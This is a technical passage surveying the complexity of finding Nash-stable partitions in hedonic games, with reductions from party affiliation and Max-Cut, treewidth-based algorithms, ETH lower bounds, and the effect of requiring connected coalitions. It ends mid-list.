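The reduction from the party affiliation game adds two players, called supernodes. Every ordinary player gets an edge of weight K to each supernode, where K is larger than the sum of all absolute weights in the party affiliation game. The supernodes get an edge of weight −M to each other, where M is larger than nK and n is the number of ordinary players.

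1. The supernodes are in different coalitions. If they were together, each would have utility at most nK − M, which is negative, and would leave.
2. Every ordinary player is with a supernode. If she were not, she could join one and gain K, which outweighs anything she could lose on her other edges.
3. There are therefore exactly two coalitions. Each offers an ordinary player the same K from its supernode, so she chooses between them by her original edges alone, just as she would choose between parties.

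Deleting the supernodes from a Nash-stable partition leaves a stable outcome of the party affiliation game. Conversely, adding one supernode to each party of a stable outcome gives a Nash-stable partition, because neither supernode wants to join the other and no ordinary player wants to give up K to be alone.

For example, let w(a,b) = −3, w(b,c) = −2 and w(a,c) = −1. The absolute weights sum to 6, so K = 7 and M = 22 work. Call the supernodes s₁ and s₂. In the partition {s₁,a,c},{s₂,b}, player a gets 7 − 1 = 6 and would get 7 − 3 = 4 by switching. Player c gets 6 and would get 5, and b gets 7 and would get 2. The partition is stable, and it separates the two pairs who dislike each other most. If a and b were together, with c on the other side, a would get 4 and would switch to c's side to get 6.

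### Games in which the moves take exponentially long

Adding the supernodes preserves the moves of the party affiliation game as well as its outcomes. Suppose the hedonic game starts with the two supernodes in different coalitions and every ordinary player in one of those coalitions. Then the supernodes never gain by moving, and an ordinary player can gain only by moving to the other supernode's coalition. The two games therefore have the same improving moves, so any long sequence of them in one game is also possible in the other.

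*Superpolynomial smoothed complexity of 3-FLIP in Local Max-Cut* (Michel and Scott, 2023) gives a clean example for local Max-Cut. Its graph starts from a single edge and adds n levels, each a chain of eight vertices, with the main weights growing by a factor of eight from one level to the next. From the given starting position, there is exactly one improving move at every step. As the moves pass along the chain at one level, they set off the entire sequence of the level below three times.

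The number of moves with n levels, L_n, satisfies L_n = 3L_(n−1) + 8 with L_0 = 2, so L_n = 6·3^n − 4. With twenty levels the graph has 164 vertices. Adding two supernodes gives a hedonic game with 166 players, who make 20,920,706,402 moves from one starting partition before they reach a stable one.

The large weights make the repetition possible. A player at a high level accepts a loss on her edge to the level below because she gains more on her heavier edges. The player at the other end of that edge suffers the same loss, which gives her a reason to move and restarts her level. Each level needs weights large enough to outweigh those of the level below, so with twenty levels, Michel and Scott's largest weight is 2^64, a twenty-digit number.

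Brandt, Bullinger and Tappe (2022), in *Single-Agent Dynamics in Additively Separable Hedonic Games*, draw the same conclusion about exponential running time from Gairing and Savani's theorem. PLS-completeness alone would show only that the moves cannot always end in polynomial time unless every problem in PLS can be solved in polynomial time, but the move-by-move correspondence makes the result hold without that condition.

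Predicting where the moves will lead is harder still. Elsässer and Tscheuschner (2010), in *Settling the Complexity of Local Max-Cut (Almost) Completely*, describe a line of work on finding a local optimum that improving moves can reach from a given starting cut. This problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, a class that contains all of NP. Because of the correspondence, it is equally hard to find a stable partition that the players of a symmetric hedonic game could reach from their current one.

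Such games may be less of a concern in practice, because they depend on finely tuned weights and a little randomness tends to disrupt them. *On the Smoothed Complexity of Combinatorial Local Search* (2022) studies symmetric hedonic games in which each edge weight is an independent random number between −1 and 1, with a probability density of at most φ. The larger φ is, the closer the weights can be to fixed values. The expected number of moves is O(3^Δ·n·m²·φ).

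The factor 3^Δ comes from counting the possible formulas for a player's gain. When a player moves, each of her edges adds its weight to her gain, subtracts it, or does neither, so there are at most 3^Δ formulas. For each formula, random weights are unlikely to give a gain that is positive but tiny. If no gain is tiny, Φ cannot rise very many times. The bound is polynomial as long as Δ grows no faster than log n, but it is of little use for games in which some players know a large fraction of the others.

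### Players with few neighbours

The supernodes in Gairing and Savani's reduction are neighbours of everyone, so the reduction does not settle whether the problem is hard when every player has only a few neighbours. Hanaka and colleagues showed that finding a Nash-stable partition of a symmetric game remains PLS-complete even when the graph has maximum degree 7.

The reduction starts from local Max-Cut, which Elsässer and Tscheuschner proved PLS-complete on graphs of maximum degree 5. Negating the weights turns this problem into a party affiliation game. A path of n + 1 players then replaces each supernode, and the supernode's edges are divided among them. The first path is p₁, ..., p_(n+1) and the second is q₁, ..., q_(n+1). The i-th ordinary player has an edge of weight K to p_i and another to q_i, where K is again larger than the sum of the absolute weights. An edge with a very large negative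 weight connects the last players of the two paths and keeps them in different coalitions.

Each path must also stay in one piece. Hanaka and colleagues ensure this by making the weights increase along it: the edge from p_i to p_(i+1) has weight i(K + 1). Suppose p_i is not with p_(i+1). The best she can have is her other path neighbour and her ordinary player, who together are worth

(i − 1)(K + 1) + K = i(K + 1) − 1.

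This is one less than the value she gives p_(i+1) alone, and no other member of p_(i+1)'s coalition can deter her, so she moves there. In a stable partition, each path player is therefore in the same coalition as the next one, so the whole path is in its last member's coalition. The two paths now play the role of the two supernodes. An ordinary player has at most seven neighbours, up to five from the Max-Cut graph and two on the paths, and a path player has at most three.

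Nobody appears to have settled a lower degree since Hanaka and colleagues' proof. Three years after that proof, *On the Smoothed Complexity of Combinatorial Local Search* still lists the bounded-degree case as open. At degree 2 or less, the graph consists of paths and cycles, and the treewidth algorithm below solves the game quickly, so the unsettled degrees are 3 to 6.

A proof that local Max-Cut is PLS-complete at degree 4 would settle the open case of degree 6 for hedonic games, because the path construction adds two to the degree. But Heimann, Hoang and Hougardy (2026), in *Exponential Local Search in Bounded-Occurrence MAX-CSP*, still describe degree 4 as open. At degree 3, Poljak proved in 1995 that every sequence of improving moves for Max-Cut has length O(n²), whatever the weights. His result doesn't carry over to hedonic games of degree 3, where players can form any number of coalitions.

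The sequence of moves can already be exponentially long at degree 6. Michel and Scott's graph has maximum degree 4, and attaching the two paths to it instead of the supernodes gives a hedonic game of degree 6 with the same forced sequence. Nobody knows whether another algorithm could find a stable partition of such games quickly.

### Maximising welfare on tree-like graphs

Small treewidth does make the problem easy. A partition that maximises Φ is Nash stable, so we can look for the maximum directly instead of following the players' moves. In general this doesn't help, because maximising total welfare is strongly NP-hard even in symmetric games. But on a graph of treewidth t, Hanaka and colleagues find the maximum in time t^(O(t))·n, given a tree decomposition of that width.

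For each bag and each way of dividing its members into coalitions, their algorithm stores one number: the highest total weight that the part of the game processed so far can reach if the bag is divided in that way. It updates these numbers as follows:

- When a player enters the bag, the algorithm adds the weights of her edges to the bag members in her coalition.
- When a player leaves the bag, it goes through every division of the remaining members and keeps the best total over all the places she could have had, with some of them or with none.
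- When two branches with the same bag meet, it adds their totals for each division and subtracts the weight of the edges inside the bag's coalitions, which both branches have counted.

At the root, the bag is empty and only one number remains, the maximum of Φ. Tracing back the choices that produced it gives the partition. A bag of t + 1 players has at most (t + 1)^(t+1) divisions, which explains the t^(O(t)) factor in the running time. The number of steps is proportional to n.

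Take the six-player graph from the first section, a square a, b, c, d with f attached to b and e attached to c. Let the weights be ab = 4, ad = 3, bc = 2, cd = −5, bf = 1 and ce = −2, and let {b,c,d} be the root bag. The branch with a contributes 7 if b and d are together, because a joins both, and 4 if they are apart, because a joins b. The branch with f always contributes 1, because f can join b in any coalition, and the branch with e contributes 0, because e is better off apart from c.

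| Division of b, c, d | Edges inside the bag | From a | From e and f | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {b,c,d} | −3 | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| {b,c},{d} | 2 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| {b,d},{c} | 0 | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| {c,d},{b} | −5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| {b},{c},{d} | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The best partition is {a,b,d,f},{c},{e}, with Φ = 8, and it is Nash stable. The second-best, {a,b,c,f},{d},{e}, is also Nash stable, so players who reached it would stay there, but the algorithm returns the best one.

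The number of steps does not depend on the size of the weights, so the algorithm can handle games in which the players' own moves take exponentially long, such as the 166-player game. That game's levels form a chain, and we can arrange its players in a path decomposition with at most eight in each bag, including both supernodes. Eight players can be divided in 4,140 ways, and each player enters and leaves the bag once, so the algorithm stores fewer than 1.4 million numbers. The players, moving one at a time, need 21 billion moves. Heimann and colleagues prove that the same gap can appear even on a path. They construct optimisation problems with five possible values per variable where every sequence of improving changes is exponentially long, although dynamic programming finds the best solution in polynomial time.

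The algorithm also helps on planar graphs, whose treewidth can be large but is at most about 3.2√n. Hanaka and colleagues obtain a running time of 2^(O(√n·log n)) on these graphs, which is much better than exponential in n, though not polynomial.

In the game on a star by Hanaka and Lampis, where the treewidth is 1, deciding whether a stable partition exists is NP-complete. If the star is symmetric, however, we can easily find a stable partition by grouping the centre with every leaf she likes and leaving each of the other leaves alone. A leaf wants to be with the centre exactly when the centre wants to be with that leaf, so no player wants to move.

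In the asymmetric star, a player may want to leave their coalition even in the partition with the highest total welfare, so an algorithm must search for stability directly. This is because how the number players are grouped among themselves affects whether the stalker stays, but not anyone's current utility.

Finding a Nash-stable partition in a symmetric game can also be hard when a star represents communication rather than values. *Hedonic Games with Graph-restricted Communication* proves that this is PLS-complete when the star shows who can communicate and every coalition must be connected in it. The leaves can still assign large positive or negative values to one another, so the graph of values can be arbitrarily dense, and the star's low treewidth does not make the problem easier.

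## How fast can Nash stability be decided when the graph is tree-like and every player has few neighbours?

If the graph has treewidth t and every player has at most Δ neighbours, an algorithm can decide in time (Δt)^(O(Δt)), up to a factor polynomial in the input length, whether a Nash-stable partition exists. Under the ETH, no algorithm can do much better. Both t and Δ have to be small, because the problem is NP-complete on stars, which have treewidth 1 but no limit on the centre's neighbours, and NP-hard when every player has at most five neighbours but the treewidth is unbounded.

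*Graphical Hedonic Games of Bounded Treewidth* (Peters, 2016) began the study of hedonic games on graphs with both bounded treewidth and bounded maximum degree Δ. The bound on Δ has some support from the anthropologist Robin Dunbar, who suggested that a person can maintain stable relationships with at most 100 to 250 others, which would also limit the degree of any social network. Peters describes the evidence that social networks have small treewidth as mixed.

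### Peters's algorithms and the gap in them

Peters gave two kinds of algorithm. The first relies on Courcelle's theorem, by which any graph property that can be written in a certain logical language is decidable in linear time on graphs of bounded treewidth. The language allows statements about sets of vertices and sets of edges. Peters translated "there is a Nash-stable partition" into this language, along with most other notions of stability, which proved the problem fixed-parameter tractable with t and Δ together as the parameter. The proof shows that an algorithm exists but does not give a practical one, because the running time in Courcelle's theorem grows faster in the parameter than any tower of exponentials of fixed height, unless P = NP.

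The second approach was meant to be faster. It deals first with connected partitions, in which every coalition is connected in the underlying graph. The algorithm represents such a partition by marking each edge whose ends are in the same coalition. It then checks the marks within distance 2 of each player to ensure that they are consistent and that she does not want to move. About Δ² edges lie that close to a player, so there are about 2^(Δ²t) ways to mark the edges near the players in a bag. Peters therefore claimed that an algorithm can decide whether a connected Nash-stable partition exists in roughly 2^(O(Δ²t))·n time.

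To drop the connectedness requirement, Peters added an edge of value 0 between any two players at distance 2. A Nash stable partition remains stable when we split each coalition into its connected pieces in this larger graph, so it is enough to look for connected partitions there. The larger graph has maximum degree at most Δ² and treewidth at most about Δt. Substituting these into the first bound gives an exponent of (Δ²)²·Δt, and hence the second claim, 2^(O(Δ⁵t))·n.

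Hanaka and Lampis found that the argument for both running times is incomplete. Two neighbours of a player can belong to the same coalition even when they are connected only through a distant part of the graph.

This matters in the following game. Player u has three neighbours, h, a and b, and values each of them at 1. Player h values u at 1, and b values u at −1. A long path of players leads from a to b, and each player on it, starting with a, values the next one at 1. All other values are zero.

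This game has no Nash-stable partition. Each player on the path cares only about the next one and will always join her, so a stable partition must put the whole path, including a and b, in one coalition. Player u cannot be in that coalition, because b would leave. Her utility is therefore at most 1, which she gets from h, and she would get 2 by joining a and b.

Suppose we mark the edge between u and h and every edge of the path, and leave the edges from u to a and b unmarked. Every local check succeeds. Each path player is in the same coalition as the next one, and b is in a different coalition from u. Nothing within distance 2 of u connects a to b, so they appear to be in separate coalitions worth 1 each, and u seems to have no reason to leave h. An algorithm that relied on these checks would wrongly report a stable partition.

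The extra edges between players at distance 2 do not help. One of them joins a and b, but the algorithm can leave it unmarked even though the marks on the path put a and b in the same coalition. Only an algorithm that follows the whole path can detect this contradiction. Checking within distance 10 or 100 would not help either, because the path can be longer.

The gap affects only the two running times. The proof through Courcelle's theorem is sound because the logical language can express that a path of marked edges, of any length, connects two players.

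### Coalitions as colours

Hanaka and Lampis avoid the problem by colouring players instead of marking edges. A stable k-colouring gives every player one of k colours so that her total value for the players of her own colour is at least zero and at least as high as her total for any other colour. Two players' colours are then enough to tell whether they are together. In the game above, each path player must have the same colour as the next, so a and b share a colour, and checking u's neighbours shows that she would gain by moving.

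Any stable colouring gives a Nash-stable partition, with one coalition for each colour. Turning a Nash-stable partition into a stable colouring is harder, because the partition may have thousands of coalitions and the algorithm is fast only if k is small. Different coalitions therefore have to share colours.

Two coalitions can share a colour if they are at distance 3 or more, because then no player has neighbours in both and no member of one has a neighbour in the other. Merging them therefore changes nobody's utility and makes no move more attractive. For example, suppose a thousand players form a path and each player is alone in a stable partition. Three colours are enough, repeated in the order red, green, blue. Each player's neighbours then have different colours from her and from each other, just as they were in different coalitions before.

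A coalition can be close to very many others. For example, a coalition that stretches along a path of a thousand players may have a different singleton next to each of them. Hanaka and Lampis show that a few colours can still be enough if we colour the coalitions in the right order, which the tree decomposition provides.

1. Form the squared graph, which has an edge between any two players at distance at most 2 in the original one. For a tree decomposition of it, add to each bag all the neighbours of its members. A bag of t + 1 players grows to at most (t + 1)(Δ + 1).
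2. If a coalition is not connected in the squared graph, split it into its connected pieces. These are at distance 3 or more from one another, so the partition remains stable.
3. Choose a root for the tree. For each coalition, find the bag closest to the root that contains one of its members, and call this its top bag.
4. Colour the coalitions in order of their top bags, starting with those closest to the root. Give each one a colour that no coalition within distance 2 of it has yet.

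Let C be the next coalition to colour, and let B be its top bag. Any coalition D that already has a colour and is within distance 2 of C must have a member in B. Suppose D had no member in B. Some member of D is a neighbour of a member of C in the squared graph, so the two share a bag. This bag lies below B because all of C's bags are at or below B. Since D is connected and avoids B, all its members lie below B too. D's top bag is then farther from the root than B, so D would not have been coloured yet, which is a contradiction.

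Since B has at most (t + 1)(Δ + 1) members, and at least one of them belongs to C, fewer than (t + 1)(Δ + 1) colours are unavailable. Therefore, (t + 1)(Δ + 1) colours are always enough. Hanaka and Lampis use the simpler value k = tΔ, which leads to the same running time.

### The algorithm

The squared graph is also useful because any bag that contained player u before step 1 contains all her neighbours afterwards. So we can decide whether each player wants to move from the colouring of a single bag.

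The algorithm works through the enlarged bags from the leaves to the root. For each colouring of a bag's members, it stores a single bit: whether the players below the bag have colours that go with this colouring and leave every player checked so far content. It updates the bits as follows:

- When a player enters the bag, the algorithm tries all k colours for her. If the bag now contains some player together with all her neighbours, it adds up that player's values for each colour and discards the colourings in which she would gain by changing hers.
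- When a player leaves the bag, it keeps a colouring of the others if at least one colour for her has survived.
- When two branches with the same bag meet, it keeps the colourings that have survived in both.

At the root the bag is empty, and the one remaining bit is the answer.

Suppose four players form a line, 1–2–3–4. Player 2 values player 1 at +1 and player 3 at −2. Player 1 values player 2 at −1, players 3 and 4 value each other at +1, and player 3 values player 2 at 0. Two bags are enough, {1,2,3} and {2,3,4}. The first contains all the neighbours of players 1 and 2, so the algorithm can check both players there. Many colourings differ only in the names of the colours, so it is enough to list the five ways to divide the three players into coalitions.

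| Division of 1, 2, 3 | Player 1 | Player 2 | Survives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2,3} | has −1, leaves | has −1, leaves | no |
| {1,2},{3} | has −1, leaves | has 1, stays | no |
| {1,3},{2} | has 0, stays | has 0, would get −1, stays | yes |
| {2,3},{1} | has 0, stays | has −2, leaves | no |
| {1},{2},{3} | has 0, stays | has 0, joins player 1 | no |

Only one division remains, and it separates players 2 and 3. In the second bag, the algorithm tries placing player 4 with player 2, with player 3 and alone. Players 3 and 4 want to be together, so the result is {1,3,4},{2}. Players 1 and 3 are indifferent to each other, but player 3's presence keeps player 2 from joining player 1. This is why the algorithm must track how a player's neighbours are grouped, not just which of them are with her.

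If player 3 valued player 2 at +2 instead of 0, she would leave player 4 to join player 2. No candidate would then remain in the second bag, so the game would have no stable partition.

A bag with K = (t + 1)(Δ + 1) members has at most K^K colourings with K colours, which is (Δt)^(O(Δt)). Hanaka and Lampis obtain a total running time of (Δt)^(O(Δt))·(n + log W)^(O(1)). The values affect this running time only through their number of digits, because the algorithm only adds and compares them.

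These numbers grow quickly. With t = 2 and Δ = 3, a bag has up to 12 players and 12^12, or about 8.9 trillion, colourings. An implementation could merge colourings that differ only in the names of the colours, which leaves 4,213,597 divisions. But in a network where each person has 100 acquaintances, a bag can contain 200 players even if the graph is a tree, and no computer could list their divisions. The algorithm is practical only for graphs much sparser than the social networks Peters had in mind.

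In nearly all cases, Hanaka and Lampis's algorithm is still faster than the one Peters claimed for general partitions. Ignoring constants, Peters's bound of 2^(Δ⁵t) is smaller than their (Δt)^(Δt) only if Δ⁴ is less than log(Δt), where all logarithms are to base 2. For Δ = 3, the treewidth t would have to exceed 8 × 10^23. The comparison still matters for theory because, when Δ is constant, both of Peters's claimed bounds become 2^(O(t)), while Hanaka and Lampis's algorithm takes time t^(O(t)). It was therefore natural to ask whether a better algorithm could match 2^(O(t)).

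### Why two coalitions are easier

The logarithm in the exponent comes from the number of coalitions, as we can see from a related problem that allows only two. Lampis (2021) studied this problem, called Min Stable Cut, in *Minimum Stable Cut and Treewidth*. Its stable outcomes are the local optima of Max-Cut with positive weights, and the task is to find one with the least total weight of edges between the two sides. This is NP-hard even on trees if the weights can be very large.

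Lampis's algorithm also enlarges the bags until each player's neighbourhood fits into a single bag, and it checks the player in that bag. The only important difference is that each player has two possible positions instead of (t + 1)(Δ + 1), so the running time is 2^(O(Δt)) up to a polynomial factor. Lampis proves that no algorithm can achieve an exponent of smaller order than Δ times the pathwidth unless the ETH fails.

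In a hedonic game, a player's neighbours can form any number of groups, so their grouping can carry more information than a two-way split. Ten neighbours have 1,024 two-way splits (10 bits) but 115,975 partitions (nearly 17 bits). For Δ neighbours, a two-way split carries Δ bits, while a partition carries about Δ log Δ bits because each neighbour can choose among up to Δ groups. The lower bounds for hedonic games use these additional bits to fit a 3-SAT formula into a smaller graph.

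### Encoding a formula in the grouping of players

Given a 3-SAT formula with n variables and m clauses, Hanaka and Lampis choose a power of two Δ below n/log n and build a game whose maximum degree is proportional to Δ. The game has m columns of players, one for each clause. The way a column's players divide into coalitions encodes a truth assignment, and every column must encode the same one.

Each column contains Δ palette players, whose coalitions serve as labels. To keep these players apart, the game has a stalker, who values each palette player in one column at 1 and a helper at 1. The helper values her at 1, and the palette players value her at −1. If two palette players shared a coalition, the stalker would leave the helper to join it, because it would be worth at least 2 to her. The palette players would then leave her. In a stable partition, the Δ palette players are therefore in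 Δ different coalitions, which we can number from 0 to Δ − 1.

The other players in a column are selection players, and each can join any of the palette coalitions. Her choice sets log Δ variables, whose truth values are the binary digits of the coalition's number. With Δ = 4, for instance, a selection player who joins coalition 2 (10 in binary) makes the first of her two variables true and the second false. About n/log Δ selection players are enough to set every variable in the formula.

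Consistency players make each column repeat the assignment of the one before it. Each column is divided into blocks of Δ players, with one consistency player per block. She assigns the block's members the values 1, 4, 16, 64 and so on, and their copies in the next column the values −1, −4, −16, −64 and so on. The members and their copies all assign her a large negative value.

If every player is in the same coalition as her copy, the values cancel, so each coalition is worth 0 to the consistency player and she is content to be alone. Now suppose some players are separated from their copies, and the largest value among them is 16. The coalition of the player with that value is worth at least 16 − 4 − 1 = 11 to the consistency player, because the larger values cancel and the smaller ones cannot offset the 16. The consistency player therefore wants to be in a coalition with players who will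 not stay with her, so the partition is not stable.

To test each clause, the game has a player s, who values a helper of her own at 2, and three literal players, who each value s at 2. Player s values each literal player at −1. If all three were with her, her utility would be at most 2 − 3 = −1 and she would leave. So at least one literal player must be in another coalition and have a utility of at least 2 there, or she would join s. This literal player values the selection player for her variable at 1, and also values at 1 each palette player whose number would make her literal true. The palette players are all in different coalitions, so she can reach 2 only if the selection player is in a coalition with a palette player whose number makes the literal true.

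A stable partition therefore gives an assignment that satisfies every clause. Conversely, Hanaka and Lampis turn any satisfying assignment into a stable partition by grouping the selection players to match it.

The pathwidth of this graph is small because the players in a column are not neighbours of one another. They are connected only through the consistency players on either side and the few players who represent the clause. A path decomposition can keep these connecting players in its bags and go through the column's players one at a time. Since one consistency player serves a whole block, the pathwidth p is O(n/(Δ log Δ)).

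For example, let n = 3,840 and Δ = 64. Each selection player encodes six variables, so a column has 640 selection players and 64 palette players. Together they form 11 blocks, and 11 consistency players connect the column to the next. Lampis's reduction for Min Stable Cut has a similar layout, but a player who can choose only between two sides encodes one variable. With the same block size, a column would have 3,840 such players and 60 players to connect it to the next.

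### Lower bounds when Δ grows

Setting Δ to about √n gives the first lower bound. Then pΔ is O(n/log n), so an algorithm that took time (pΔ)^(o(pΔ)) would solve 3-SAT in time 2^(o(n)), contradicting the ETH. The values in the game increase by a factor of four from one player in a block to the next and reach 2^(O(√n)), but an extra factor polynomial in them would still keep the running time at 2^(o(n)). Hanaka and Lampis conclude that under the ETH, no algorithm decides whether a Nash-stable partition exists in time (pΔ)^(o(pΔ))·(nW)^(O(1)). Since t ≤ p, the bound also holds with t in place of p.

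Because the running time depends on both t and Δ, a matching algorithm and lower bound do not settle the question as they would with a single parameter. Another algorithm may be slower for some combinations of t and Δ and faster for others. Lampis gives the example of a running time of 2^(Δ²+t). Such an algorithm would not contradict any known result when Δ = √n, since then Δ² = n, yet it would be much faster than (Δt)^(Δt) on graphs whose treewidth is far larger than their maximum degree.

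The construction works for a range of values of Δ, so it can rule out this example. If we set Δ to about n^(1/4) instead, Δ² is about √n and the pathwidth is at most of order n^(3/4). Then Δ² + t is o(n), so the algorithm would again solve 3-SAT too quickly.

At the far end of the range, Hanaka and Lampis set Δ to about n/(2 log n), so that Δ log Δ is proportional to n and the pathwidth is bounded by a constant. Under the ETH, no algorithm therefore runs in time Δ^(o(Δ))·(nW)^(O(1)), even on graphs of constant pathwidth. This rules out improving the dependence on Δ to 2^(O(Δ)), for example, even if the running time can grow as any function of t.

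A different construction is needed when Δ is constant. A selection player then has only a constant number of palette coalitions to choose from, and a column needs a number of players proportional to n. The pathwidth is then also proportional to n, so the argument rules out only algorithms that run in time 2^(o(p)). It leaves open whether the 2^(O(t)) running time claimed by Peters is possible for bounded degree.

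### A lower bound for constant degree and constant values

The second construction again uses palette and selection players, but replaces each with a long path of players through all the columns. Every player on a path values the previous player at 1 and has no other preferences, so a stable partition puts the whole path in one coalition. There are √n palette paths and about 2n/log n selection paths. Each selection path can join any of √n palette coalitions, and this choice encodes the values of (log n)/2 variables.

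Every two palette paths are kept apart by their own pair of players, x and y, in a separate column, because a single stalker for all the paths would have too many neighbours. Player x gives the value 1 to y and to the first path's player in that column, and −1 to the second path's player. Player y gives −1 to all three, so y will accept only a coalition without them, and x will keep following y unless x can get 1 elsewhere. If the two paths are in different coalitions, x gets 1 by joining the first. If they are in the same coalition, their values cancel, so x keeps following y and the partition never becomes stable.

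For the clauses, Hanaka and Lampis use many players with few neighbours each. Each clause has one checker for every combination of one of its three literals and a palette number that would make that literal true. The checker gets 1 from the palette path with that number and 1 from the selection path that represents the literal's variable, so she can get 2 if the two paths are in the same coalition, which happens only if the literal is true. A chain of intermediate players connects her to the selection path so that nobody on that path has too many neighbours. Her other option is a player who is also worth 2 to her, in a separate chain r₁, r₂, r₃, … that has one player for each checker of the clause.

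Each chain player gives −1 to her own checker (−2 in the case of r₁), −1 to the previous chain player, 1 to a helper and 2 to the next chain player. Suppose all the checkers join the chain. Then r₁'s utility is at most −2 + 1 = −1 unless r₂ is in her coalition. With r₁ in her coalition, r₂'s utility is at most −1 − 1 + 1 = −1 unless r₃ is there too, and so on along the chain. The last player has nobody after her, so her utility is −1 and she leaves.

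In a stable partition, at least one checker must therefore get her value of 2 elsewhere, so the clause contains a true literal. If one checker stays away, the player she would have joined no longer needs the next one, so the chain can break there and the rest of it can become stable. Each chain player also values one extra player at −2, and placing that player with the next chain player removes her incentive to follow.

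Each bag in a path decomposition of this graph needs to hold only two neighbouring columns and the players for one clause, so the pathwidth p is O(n/log n). An algorithm running in time p^(o(p))·n^(O(1)) would then solve 3-SAT in time 2^(o(n)). Hanaka and Lampis's third lower bound therefore rules out this running time under the ETH, even when Δ and W are constant.

The same bound holds if coalitions must be connected, so it contradicts both of Peters's running times. Unless the ETH is false, no correction to the proof could establish them.

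| Range | Running time that the ETH excludes |
|---|---|
| p and Δ both grow | (pΔ)^(o(pΔ))·(nW)^(O(1)) |
| p constant, Δ grows | Δ^(o(Δ))·(nW)^(O(1)) |
| Δ and W constant, p grows | p^(o(p))·n^(O(1)) |

Together the three bounds leave little room to improve on (Δt)^(O(Δt)). This is still much smaller than for core stability, where the best possible dependence on the same two parameters is double-exponential under the ETH, as Hanaka, Köhler and Lampis (2024) proved in *Core Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games of Low Treewidth*.

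The construction for constant degree also gives a hardness result that does not depend on the ETH. It is a polynomial-time reduction from 3-SAT, and counting the arcs shows that each player in the resulting game has at most five neighbours and each value is at most 2 in absolute value. Deciding whether a Nash-stable partition exists is therefore NP-hard even under both restrictions. The reduction by Sung and Dimitrov also used bounded values, but every player in it had a nonzero value for every other player.

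## Does it help to require that every coalition be connected in the graph?

Requiring connected coalitions helps a great deal when some players have many neighbours. It makes Nash stability easy to decide on trees, including stars, and allows a pseudo-polynomial algorithm on graphs of small treewidth. When every player has few neighbours, it helps much less.

There are practical reasons to require connected coalitions. In the stable partition of the stalker game on a star, the players for 30, 33 and 37 share a coalition with b₁ although none of the four has any opinion of the others, and it is hard to say what would bring them together. Igarashi and Elkind, in *Hedonic Games with Graph-restricted Communication*, give the example of a gas pipeline network, where two unconnected cities could hardly arrange a trade without intermediaries. Bilò, Gourvès and Monnot (2025), in *On a Simple Hedonic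 Game with Graph-Restricted Communication*, go further and allow a coalition only if one member is linked to all the others and can coordinate them.

Splitting a coalition into its connected parts changes nobody's utility, as Peters points out, because no player values anyone in another part. The requirement therefore makes no difference to core stability, since a group blocks a partition exactly when it blocks the split one. It can make a difference to Nash stability, which also depends on which coalitions a player could join, and splitting creates new ones. The four-player line of the previous section has only one Nash-stable partition, {1,3,4},{2}. Players 1 and 3 are not neighbours, so {1,3,4} is not connected, and the game has no connected Nash-stable partition. In {1,3,4},{2}, player 3 keeps player 2 from joining player 1. Without player 3 in player 1's coalition, player 2 joins player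 1, player 1 leaves, and these moves repeat forever.

### Stars and trees

On a star, any connected coalition with two or more members contains the centre s. So a connected partition consists of the coalition containing s and the remaining leaves, each on its own, and we only have to decide which leaves join s.

Most of these decisions are forced. A leaf that likes s must be with her, since otherwise it would join her, and a leaf that dislikes s must be alone. A leaf that is indifferent to s can be with her or alone, and it should join her exactly when she likes it. Its presence then raises her utility, and she has no reason to leave her coalition to join it. If s dislikes the leaf, leaving it alone does no harm, because she would never move to join it.

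Now only s might want to move. The partition is stable if her utility is at least zero and at least her value for each leaf in a coalition by itself. If either condition fails, no other choice of leaves would satisfy both, so the game has no connected Nash-stable partition.

Here is an example with four leaves:

| Leaf | Its value for s | Value s gives it | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | +1 | −3 | with s |
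| b | 0 | +5 | with s |
| c | 0 | −2 | alone |
| d | −1 | +4 | alone |

Player s has utility −3 + 5 = 2 and would get 4 by joining d, so there is no connected stable partition. Without the connectivity requirement, a stable partition exists, because c can form a coalition with d. Joining {c,d} would give s only 4 − 2 = 2, so she stays where she is. The hardness proof on stars uses the same trick, with number players in the role of c.

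The same reasoning works on any tree. The algorithm picks a root and goes through the players from the bottom up. For each player x, it works out whether the subtree rooted at x can be stable if x is with her parent, and whether it can be stable if she is not. The answers for her children show which of them must be in her coalition, which must be out of it, and which can be either. Those that can be either should join exactly when x likes them. On a tree, two neighbours of x are connected only through x, so any neighbours outside her coalition are in different coalitions, and each of those coalitions is worth to her only her value for the one neighbour in it. One comparison again decides whether she stays. The number of steps is proportional to the number of players, even if the values are hundred-digit numbers.

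### Preferences given by Boolean rules

This argument needs utilities to be sums. If they are not, connected coalitions do not rescue even the star.

In 2009, Elkind and Wooldridge proposed hedonic coalition nets (HC-nets), a more general way to write down preferences. Each player has a list of rules with payoffs, such as "5 if b and c are in my coalition and d is not", and her utility for a coalition is the sum of the payoffs of the rules it satisfies. An additively separable game is the special case in which every rule names one player.

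Peters's hardness proof for HC-nets on stars has a stalker at the centre who wants to join any group of leaves except the triples in an Exact Cover instance. It therefore needs groups of leaves, which are not connected. Hanaka and Lampis found a proof that does without them. Given a 3-SAT formula with m clauses, they put a player s at the centre and add one leaf for each clause and two for each variable x, standing for "x" and "not x". The clause players like s, and the variable players are indifferent to everything. The centre has the following rules:

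- She loses 1 for each clause player in her coalition.
- She loses 1 for each variable whose two players are both in her coalition.
- For each clause, and for each of the at most seven ways to set its variables that make it true, she gains 1 if the players for that setting are with her and their opposites are not.

All m clause players accept only coalitions that contain s, and their presence lowers her utility by m. She can gain at most 1 from each clause, so her utility reaches 0 only if she gains 1 from every clause and her coalition never contains both players for the same variable. The variable players in her coalition then define a satisfying assignment. Conversely, any satisfying assignment gives a stable partition.

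The variable players are indifferent leaves, like b and c in the table above. If s's preferences were given by sums, she could judge each of these players separately, but with rules, whether she wants one depends on which others are present, and n variables allow 2^n combinations.

### An algorithm for graphs with cycles

On a graph with cycles, two neighbours of x can be in the same coalition without x, connected by another route. A coalition she might join can then be worth the sum of several values, and the simple comparison no longer works. Hanaka and Lampis deal with this by dynamic programming over a tree decomposition. For each bag, their algorithm stores every possible combination of the following:

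1. how the members of the bag divide into coalitions in the final partition;
2. which of them are already connected to each other through players processed so far;
3. each member's utility so far in her own coalition;
4. what each member would get, so far, in the coalition of each other member;
5. the most that each member could get from a coalition whose players all lie below the bag.

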